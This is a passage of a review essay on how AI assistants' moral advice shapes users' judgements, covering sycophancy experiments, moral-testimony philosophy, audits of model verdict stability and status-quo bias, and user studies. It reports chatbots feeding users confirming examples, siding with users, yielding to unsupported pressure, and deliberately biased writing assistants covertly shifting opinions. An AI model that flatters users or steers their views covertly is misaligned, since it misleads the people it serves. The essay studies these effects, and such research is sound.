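An assistant can also increase confidence without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a user who states a hypothesis, receives examples chosen to fit it, and treats them as a fair sample of the world. Suppose 100 people each think explanation A is 60 per cent likely and explanation B 40 per cent likely. About 60 will mention A and 40 will mention B, and each will see examples that fit the explanation they mentioned. If this continues for long enough, about 60 people will become sure of A and 40 of B, so everyone will be more certain although the group is no closer to the truth.

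To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, in which players try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Here the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and everyone first saw 2-4-6. Participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another set from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They made three guesses. Someone who guessed "numbers rising by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule, or 2-8-14, which fits only the rule. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

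| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave sets from a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chose sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chose sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ran the game with no instructions on choosing sets | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Results from the random sets and the chatbot's default behaviour differed by a large and statistically clear margin. People who received random sets did best and also lost the most confidence, appropriately, since most of them were still wrong. People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident in guesses that were nearly always wrong.

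The evidence for the proposed mechanism is more mixed. People who saw sets that fitted their guess ended up much more confident than people who saw sets that contradicted it, as the model predicts, but the difference in how many found the rule was not statistically significant. In the random group, 16.1 per cent dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, against 1.8 per cent of those who saw confirming sets, which may have affected the comparison. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was instructed to praise participants' thinking, 11.8 per cent found the rule, so praise does not seem to explain why the default chatbot was so unhelpful. Batista and Griffiths suggest, among other explanations, that the chatbot may treat a stated guess as a request for supporting examples. They also acknowledge that a low-stakes number game may be a poor guide to deep-seated political or social beliefs.

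### Fields where it takes an expert to recognise one

The experimenters in the number game knew its rule. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen considers fields in which outsiders have no comparable standard. He calls a field a cognitive island if non-experts have no test for telling good work from bad and the field has no connection to another field that offers such a test. Particle physics meets only the first condition. Most people cannot judge a physicist's work, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works.

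Nguyen thinks morality is plausibly an island, though he does not try to prove it. Good moral advice produces good decisions, but recognising a good decision already takes moral judgement. The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded from this that moral experts are useless, because the people who need them cannot identify them. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. A person may have a friend who reaches the same conclusions as she does, but much faster, or one who is perceptive about something she tends to miss, such as racial insensitivity. If the friend's judgement has been good where she can assess it, she has reason to trust it where she cannot. She can even come to regard someone as wiser than herself, if that person's arguments keep changing her mind and still seem better to her on reflection.

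People choose advisers using the same judgement that the advisers are supposed to improve. Someone whose moral sense is badly flawed will tend to pick advisers with the same flaws, whose advice will make the flaws worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that people can end up in one without being lazy or acting in bad faith.

Morality may be less isolated than this suggests, because many moral disagreements depend partly on facts, such as whether Maria's colleague would lose his job, and an assistant can have a track record on those. Where the disagreement is purely moral, sycophancy makes Nguyen's problem worse. His advice-seekers begin by looking for people whose judgements match their own. An assistant that adopts the user's view will pass that test whatever the user believes, so passing it is no evidence of good judgement. The test would be somewhat more informative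 if the user asked for the assistant's view before revealing her own.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Some philosophers think Maria would lose something by deferring to an assistant's moral judgement, even if she could be sure that judgement was excellent. It seems odd to believe that euthanasia is wrong purely because someone said so, whereas believing a mechanic about an engine seems unremarkable. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys possible explanations, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that deferring damages one's character.

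Her own explanation, developed in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), concerns moral understanding, which she takes to consist of the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions for oneself. If Maria reports her colleague because the assistant told her to, she may know that reporting him is right without grasping why. She would then be unprepared for a case in which the sum is trivial or the colleague's child is ill. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's contrast between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and someone who merely has access to one. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects the argument with Kant's demand that people act because of their duty and not merely in line with it. A person who acts only on instructions does not meet that demand, but could if she grasped the reasons.

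The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives at most knowledge, but denies that ignoring reliable testimony brings anyone closer to understanding. If Maria does not understand the case and disregards good advice, she has neither understanding nor knowledge. This seems right, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether relying on advice over many years would weaken the abilities that Hills values.

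*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* challenges Hills's account of understanding. It argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that a definition based on explaining and inferring cannot account for how much people learn from their own experience. The effect on other people also matters. If Maria's own judgement would lead her to ruin an innocent colleague and reliable advice would prevent it, her moral development seems a poor reason to ignore the advice.

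Hills's argument is strongest against advice that gives only a verdict. Advice that comes with reasons can supply the explanations she asks for, if the person understands them and could apply them to other cases. Assistants usually give reasons, but a user may read only the conclusion.

### An adviser that works from the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that would avoid some of these problems by leaving the choice of principles to the user. They argue that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information. For example, someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin end up. The user would enter her values, and the software would gather the relevant facts and rank her options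 by how well they satisfy those values. All its advice would therefore be conditional, telling her what she ought to do if she holds those principles.

Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser would give different people different verdicts. To keep it from serving a psychopath as readily as a morally good person, they would add basic filters, chosen with the help of moral experts, such as one against advising anyone to kill or steal.

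They expect some of its advice to strike users as wrong and count this as an advantage. It might advise a user who says she believes in a demanding form of altruism to give away half her income. She could then give more than she does now, settle for giving a third, or decide that she does not hold the principle after all. In each case she would be adjusting her principles and her judgements to fit each other, which philosophers call seeking reflective equilibrium.

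Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider the risk that machines offering moral advice will make people lose moral skills. They argue that merely telling people what to do does not improve their motivation, and that these machines should inspire people to act morally rather than serve as authorities.

Another problem is who should set the filters. Nguyen argues that if morality is a cognitive island, people with different moral outlooks will not agree on who the experts are, so any panel that sets the filters will be controversial. Few people would object to a filter against murder, but a filter on advice about abortion would start a dispute that no panelist's credentials could settle. The proposal works best for cases like the cup, in which the user knows what she values and lacks only facts, because much of the advice is then factual and she could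 in principle check it. It helps less when her principles conflict, because the adviser needs to know how much weight she gives each one, and that may be what she was hoping to find out.

Unlike this design, today's general-purpose assistants answer moral questions without first asking for the user's principles, so their training determines much of the weighing that Giubilini and Savulescu wanted to leave to the user.

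### A checked proof and a moral verdict

Nguyen gives number theory as an example of a field that outsiders cannot judge, and says he could not tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. Proof-checking software changes the situation for outsiders like him. A person or machine writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows a fixed set of logical rules. The author's reputation and eloquence make no difference, and anyone can run the check again.

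Acceptance by such a program is very strong evidence that a proof is valid, because the program would hardly ever accept a faulty one. Suppose it accepted every valid proof and only one in 10,000 faulty ones. By Bayes' rule, a person who gave a proof a 10 per cent chance of being valid should raise this to 99.9 per cent after a single check. She would not need to understand the proof or even trust the system that wrote it. An expert must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof.

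A program could check only part of a moral verdict. If an assistant tells Maria to report her colleague, software could in principle confirm that the verdict follows from stated premises, such as that padding an expense claim is theft and that loyalty does not excuse concealing theft. Maria could also look up her employer's rules. But she has no independent way to check the premise about loyalty. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whom Nguyen cites, observes that there is no moral equivalent of an eye test to show whose judgment is sound. If someone built a program to serve as one, people who disagreed about loyalty would also disagree about whether it worked.

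## Tests of the moral positions that assistants put forward

Researchers can find out which moral positions assistants put forward by sending models the same questions thousands of times and counting the answers. These tests involve no users, so they show what advice people could receive but not how it affects them.

### Advice that favours existing policies

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*. In one example from the study, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 per cent. The chatbot advises against the pause. If the staffer instead says that the pause is already policy and asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

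The researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots each received the resulting 4,800 prompts, giving 28,800 responses. Another AI model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

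On average, the chatbots advised going ahead about 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new, or about twice as often for existing plans. The study also reports that the odds of this advice were 7.5 times as high for existing plans, which does not mean that the chatbots gave it 7.5 times as often. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The averages give odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 and 0.34 / 0.66 = 0.52, which differ by a factor of only 4.5. The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares similar dilemmas with each other. Suppose the chatbots advised going ahead with 90 per cent of existing plans and 55 per cent of new ones in half of the dilemmas, and 50 and 12 per cent in the other half. The averages would be 70 and 33.5 per cent, but the odds within each half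 would differ by a factor of more than seven.

In the turbine example, the chatbot also answered no to both of the staffer's questions, so a habit of saying no could explain part of the pattern, at least in dilemmas worded like that one. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research that found such a habit, with models sometimes reversing their recommendation when a question was reworded to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". The models were also more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

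The tendency to favour existing plans seems widespread, since differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the variation in the policy answers. The researchers found no strong sign of it in recipes, 40 per cent of which were vegetarian or vegan, or in home heating advice, where 21 per cent of recommendations were for heat pumps. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them.

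### What changes a model's verdict

If a model's moral verdicts depend on how a user phrases a question, the model has no single position for users to adopt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether verdicts change with phrasing, using 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. They used a model to rewrite each post in 11 ways that kept the conflict the same. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

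| Change to the post | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface detail | Removing a sentence or changing the weather | 7.5% |
| Hint about blame | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

The surface edits had hardly any effect beyond the models' existing inconsistency. With unedited posts, the models failed to give the same verdict three times running in 8.3 per cent of cases. Retelling the story from a different point of view had a much larger effect, but those versions also dropped the forum's jargon, which may explain part of the difference. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, changing 8.9 per cent of the time.

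Hints did not always help the narrator. One man had questioned his girlfriend for drinking caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three blamed him. Across all posts, this kind of self-defence slightly increased the share of verdicts against the narrator.

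The format of the request also mattered. On a sample of unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Sending the post with no instructions, which is closer to how people use an assistant, changed 55 per cent. Without instructions, the models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2 per cent of cases, down from 38.2 per cent, and often offered support and practical advice instead. This fits an audit of 11 models, which found that they sided with users more often than people do. The 55 per cent figure is rough, because a model had to sort the free-form answers into verdicts, and two people who sorted some of them agreed on only 66 per cent. The sample also contained equal numbers of each verdict, which gave it a larger share of verdicts that changed easily than the full collection had.

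Some changes to a story are morally relevant, so a model that changes its verdict is not always at fault. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. In the basic versions, 19 of the models mostly kept to the moral rule. The researchers then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into family. Most of these additions made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule. In a small survey of 132 people, the same additions shifted answers by 8 to 12 points. But people responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to consequences.

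A change of verdict caused by a bad smell is harder to defend. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short descriptions of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences before moral questions. In one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, unpleasant descriptions cut the probability of choosing the plainly right action by about 30 percentage points. But the gap between unpleasant and neutral descriptions was at most about 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any description at all. The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, the only large model in the main tests, so the smaller models' results may be a poor guide to the assistants most people use.

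Users also challenge assistants' answers. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving reasons. They used factual and moral questions from published tests, each with two possible answers. The results under strong pressure were as follows.

| Type of question | Left the answer key's answer under pressure | Moved to the answer key's answer under pressure |
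|---|---|---|
| Factual | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 37.1% | 36.8% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can to some extent distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones. The moral half of this conclusion is weak. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral answer key only 50.3 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Since the key is so weakly related to the models' own answers, there is no reason to expect pressure towards it to work better than pressure away from it. The test does show that unsupported claims of agreement can change moral answers, and that models differ greatly in how often they change them. GPT-4o changed 13.1 per cent of its answers that had matched the key, while GPT-4o-mini changed 68.2 per cent. Telling the models to judge independently reduced the average rate from 37.1 to 16.3 per cent.

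Most of the models in these stability tests were at least a year old by late 2026, so the rates may differ for current assistants.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Asking a second assistant to check the first adds little if they all say the same thing. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how similar pairs of answers were, using software that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while average scores for different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers were variations on "time is a river", and a smaller group were variations on "time is a weaver".

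Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to using unrelated answers as the baseline for similarity, because two descriptions of the same phone case will share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still had similarity scores above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and that changing the prompt made answers more diverse.

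Neither study collected answers from people, so the evidence shows that models' answers resemble each other, but not that they are more alike than human answers would be. If a thousand people wrote a metaphor about time, many of them might choose a river too.

Most of those requests were for creative writing or general information, so they are weak evidence about moral views. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that two models gave the same verdict on 70.8 per cent of the Reddit posts on average. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because more than half of all verdicts blamed only the other party. Two models that each chose this verdict so often would agree on at least a third of the posts even if they ignored the content. A second opinion from another model will therefore differ fairly often on everyday conflicts, but on the policy dilemmas it would probably show the same preference for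 the status quo.

### Whose moral views the answers resemble

Earlier work found that models lean towards Western values. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi and Papadopoulou, 2025) compared models' ratings of how justifiable various acts are with people's answers to two international surveys, the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Survey. For many older or smaller models, the correlation with people's answers was close to zero or negative. It was substantially higher for newer models such as GPT-4o, although some topics and regions remained difficult.

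A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings without matching them, because correlation measures only whether the two rise and fall together. A model that rated every act 20 points more acceptable than people did would have a perfect correlation with them. A model that reproduces differences between countries may simply have learned what people in each country think, so this result is weak evidence of the position it takes when nobody mentions a country.

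An assistant's moral position may also depend on the language of the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the moral values expressed in a scenario, such as care for others, predicted models' verdicts differently in different languages. These differences only partly matched known differences between human cultures. The same assistant may therefore give different advice about the same act in English and in Chinese, and its advice in either language may not reflect what most speakers of that language believe.

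### From similar answers to similar users

Even if assistants favour the existing order or resemble each other, their users will not necessarily converge. As in the example of Ana and Ben, the result also depends on how far people move towards the answers they hear, which tests on models cannot measure. If people do not move at all, identical advice from every assistant leaves their views as far apart as before. With biased assimilation, it could push their views further apart.

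Researchers also don't know how similar the models' answers are outside the laboratory. They send every model the same text, but two people who have quarrelled will describe the quarrel differently, and the results on point of view suggest that this could affect the verdict each person gets.

An assistant's preference for existing policy could also preserve disagreement between countries. Suppose one country requires wind turbines to pause for migrating birds and its neighbour does not. An assistant that favours existing policy would tell users in the first country to keep the rule and users in the second not to introduce it. If users followed this advice, opinion would become more uniform within each country, but the difference between the countries would remain or grow.

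Researchers have to study people to measure how much an assistant's answers change users' moral judgements. They can ask participants for a judgement, show an assistant's answer to a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone again.

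## Experiments with brief moral advice and suggested text

In the earliest of these experiments, people read some advice and then gave their judgement only once. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They report in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) that it argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. They then used its answers to test whether such advice changes people's minds.

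### Advice about a runaway trolley

Each participant read one of ChatGPT's answers, assigned at random, and then considered one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

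In the bridge version, 63 per cent of people whom ChatGPT advised in favour of the sacrifice said that pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25 per cent of those it advised against it. When the advice carried the moral adviser's label, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent. Advice also shifted judgements in the switch version, with statistically significant effects under both labels. Krügel and colleagues conclude that knowing the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. But the gap in the bridge version was 38 points with ChatGPT's label and 55 with the adviser's, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

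Participants underestimated this influence. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, while only 67 per cent thought the same of the other participants. But the judgements they imagined making without the advice still differed clearly according to which advice they had read, which would not have happened if they had discounted it correctly.

The results cover 767 of the 1,851 people who took part. Following their preregistered plan, Krügel and colleagues excluded anyone who could not afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. This may have inflated the effect, because people who followed the advice may also have remembered it better. If the advice had no effect on the people excluded, the 38-point gap would shrink to about 16 points across all participants.

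The experiment also had no group without advice, so the gap combines the effects of advice for and against the sacrifice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added such a comparison in Japan. Of 111 people who received no advice, 50.5 per cent approved of using the switch and 22.5 per cent of pushing the stranger. A second study gave other participants advice written by GPT-4 but attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. The advice changed judgements about the switch, but there was no statistically clear difference between any of the groups in the bridge version. Ikeda suggests that advice has less influence on decisions that rest on strong negative emotions.

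The unadvised group answered a separate survey some weeks earlier, so the comparison with that group was not randomized. The comparison between people who received opposite advice was randomized, and its result for the bridge version conflicts with Krügel's. Ikeda seems to have kept all participants in the analysis, which would explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. The size of the effect in the bridge version is therefore uncertain.

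Advice like this would not necessarily make people's views more alike. ChatGPT's answers in December 2022 contradicted each other, so users who followed them would have split more or less at random. If ChatGPT had consistently recommended pushing the stranger, and people had responded as Krügel's participants did, most would have approved of pushing, reversing the usual majority view.

### Advice without an argument

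The reasons ChatGPT gave for its advice might have persuaded people. To test this, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used two of the original answers, each with and without its argument. They used only the bridge dilemma and again excluded people who could not identify the advice and its source, which left 1,269 participants. The table shows how many said it was right to push the stranger.

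| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Participants followed ChatGPT's advice no more often when it included an argument than when the argument was deleted, though they found it more plausible with the argument. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated its plausibility at an average of 3.95 with the argument and 3.29 without it.

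Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that settles a moral dilemma, because choosing between two bad outcomes is distressing, and that they justify their decision to themselves afterwards. As evidence, they cite ratings from participants who followed the advice. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT credited the source with less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, but they found the same advice more plausible. Krügel and colleagues think they were compensating for the chatbot's lack of authority.

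This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiment did not measure distress or relief. The published version, *Justification optional*, is more cautious, saying that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape". A simpler possibility is that the arguments contained little that people did not already know, since anyone who has read the dilemma can see that pushing one man would save five but kill him.

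Results from less harrowing dilemmas also count against the idea that people follow advice to escape a hard choice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked people in Britain about everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would fetch $300 online. Few people would be desperate to escape that choice, but advice still changed participants' answers. In an experiment with 490 people who gave their view before and after the advice, selfish and altruistic advice produced changes that differed by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale.

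Before giving this advice, the assistant answered several other questions, sensibly for some participants and absurdly for the rest. It told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants who saw the absurd answers trusted the assistant much less, but its moral advice influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence about whom to trust, but these participants seem to have made little use of it.

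In a further experiment, 663 people received advice to take the selfish option. The advice came with good reasons, with ridiculous reasons (for instance, that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply), or with a restatement of the dilemma in place of reasons. Good reasons were not detectably more persuasive than no reasons. On the 100-point scale, people moved about 7 points towards the selfish option after advice without reasons, and about 7 points away from it after ridiculous reasons. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that ridiculous reasons would backfire, and they treat the result cautiously.

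They conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, checking it only for obvious faults. This habit worries Hills because someone who adopts a verdict this way may not understand why it is right. In a dissertation, Wolff found that AI and human advisers were about equally persuasive, and similarly interprets reliance on AI advice as a way to save effort. Saving effort is a better explanation than escaping distress because it accounts for both the laptop and trolley results.

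### A scripted group and a scripted machine

Reasons did seem to matter in an experiment modelled on Asch's. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of 18 moral dilemmas, most of them variations on the trolley problem. In one group, each participant joined a video call with six people who worked for the experimenters and gave identical answers. The participant spoke fifth. Two more groups heard answers from what they believed was an AI system but was actually a hidden assistant playing recordings of a robotic voice. One of these groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of justification. A control group answered without any influence.

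On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against accepted moral norms. Participants answered aloud and then wrote their answers on individual forms. The researchers scored conformity as the average distance from reference answers, so a lower score means more conformity.

| Source of the scripted answers | Conformity score | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
|---|---|---|
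| Human group | 1.12 | 56.15% |
| "AI" with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| "AI" with bare answers | 1.56 | 0.8% |

By this measure, people conformed about as much to the AI that gave reasons as to the human group. They conformed much less to the AI that gave only answers (d = 0.80 for the difference between the two AI groups).

More than half the time, participants said one thing in front of the human group and wrote something else on their own form, which suggests that the group exerted mainly normative influence (pressure to fit in). In interviews, some said they felt anxious and feared being judged. A participant who had heard the AI's bare answers did not feel this pressure: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

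People who heard the AI's reasons nearly always wrote the same answer in private that they had given aloud. If the reasons changed their answers, this points to informational influence, as Deutsch and Gerard would have expected of a trusted machine. People who heard only the AI's answer changed theirs in private even less often, but this is probably less informative, because people who ignore an adviser have no public concession to take back. Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasoning could change attitudes for longer than group pressure does, but they did not test this with a follow-up. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts that were still present after two weeks in 53 people who had discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot.

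The paper has serious inconsistencies. It describes the scripted answers as deontological, yet one sample justification favours an option because it "preserves more lives", and the discussion says the AI's reasoning led people towards utilitarian answers. It also says the reference answers for the conformity score came from the control group, whose views the script was meant to contradict. If so, a low score would mean participants had resisted the script, and the ranking in the table would be reversed. The scores alone cannot show which reading is correct, but the interviews fit the researchers' interpretation better, since people who heard bare answers often dismissed the machine as badly trained.

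The groups were also small, about 40 people each, and no one interacted with a real assistant. All the researchers work for Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI systems, though they declare no conflict of interest. Even if their interpretation is right, the experiment shows conformity to a source rather than movement towards a moral consensus, because the source argued against the prevailing view.

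### When reasons might matter

The findings about reasons could differ because the Russian study was weak. It compared two AI groups with about 80 people in total, whereas Krügel's follow-up had 1,269 participants, and Landes and colleagues' comparison of good reasons with no reasons included more than 400. The two larger experiments also reached the same result using different kinds of dilemma, so they deserve more weight on the effect of a single piece of advice.

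There may also be a real difference. The Russian participants heard a robotic voice give a dozen answers that most of them would have found wrong. Without an explanation, they could conclude that the machine was faulty, and several said so. A short justification made it seem competent; one participant assumed that it had "all these moral norms uploaded". Someone who reads one recommendation from ChatGPT has less reason to suspect a fault. Justifications might therefore matter mainly when advice would otherwise look like a mistake, which would fit the finding that people check advice only for obvious faults.

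This explanation does not easily account for one result. Most people think it wrong to push the stranger off the bridge, but 77 per cent of participants agreed when ChatGPT recommended it without giving reasons. A dozen surprising answers may make people doubt an adviser when one does not. Researchers could test this by varying the number of surprising answers and whether the assistant explains them. They would also need to keep the answers the same length, as Landes and colleagues did, because the Russian participants who heard reasons also listened to the machine for longer.

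### Suggested text

An assistant can also influence people who have not asked for its opinion, by suggesting how to finish their sentences. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early test by Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those who had the assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote unaided to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say that they held the same opinion. Most did not notice the assistant's slant.

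The effect on stated opinions matters more than the effect on the paragraphs, because someone may accept a suggested phrase to save typing without believing it. Sterling Williams-Ceci and others at Cornell and elsewhere have since studied these opinions in two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports that participants' attitudes, surveyed after the writing task, had moved towards the assistant's position. The shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

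About 30 per cent of participants accepted none of the suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too, so the assistant seems able to influence people who do not adopt its words. This evidence is weaker than the main result because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may differ from the rest in other ways. The assistant also had a stronger effect than a fixed list of similar suggestions, so reading the arguments does not fully explain the shift. Perhaps suggestions have more influence when they appear while someone is still deciding what to say.

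The researchers deliberately biased the assistants, so the experiments show what a biased assistant can do but don't measure how biased commercial assistants are. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, called deliberately built-in bias "a very plausible scenario" in a statement that Scientific American quoted.

A shift in the average also does not show whether people's views became more alike. If everyone moved up the scale by half a point, they would still be as far apart as before.

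Williams-Ceci and her co-authors told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. In the trolley experiments, telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT likewise did little to reduce its influence.

A warning had more effect in a task where participants could check the answers by looking. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, some with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of pattern. In the first phase, people who were told that the AI could make mistakes misclassified 32 per cent of those patterns, almost as many as the 35 per cent for people who weren't told. In the second phase, those who had been told misclassified 15 per cent and those who hadn't misclassified 24 per cent,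 compared with 6 per cent for people who had worked without the AI. People who doubt the AI's answer in this task can look at the cells again, but people writing about a social issue have no similar way to find out whether a suggestion has already changed their opinion, even if they reread and reject it.

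## Experiments with longer moral conversations and a follow-up

In most experiments on brief advice, people gave their verdicts immediately afterwards, so the results are little evidence of how long the influence lasts. Two research teams, at the University of Cambridge and the University of Hong Kong, had people talk to a chatbot about moral questions and asked them the same questions again two weeks later. Both concluded in 2026 that the conversations had changed people's morality for at least that long, but the Cambridge team's evidence is much stronger.

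### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from overall consequences. The 124 people in their first experiment first answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed every dilemma with their chatbot before giving a verdict, averaging about 49 exchanges in all. Two weeks later, they answered the same 20 dilemmas alone again.

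Someone who refuses to harm one person to save two may feel strongly about the rule against harming, or may just care little about the total harm. To separate these tendencies, the researchers used a method called process dissociation, which compares two kinds of dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives the example of a driver who can avoid a mother and her child only by swerving into an old woman. Swerving breaks the rule against harming but causes less total harm. In the paired version, the driver would swerve into a group of children, which breaks the rule and also causes more total harm.

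The method assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability U. When she does not, she rejects the harmful act on principle with probability D. It follows that

U = (rejection rate when both principles forbid the harm) − (rejection rate when they conflict)

D = (rejection rate when they conflict) / (1 − U).

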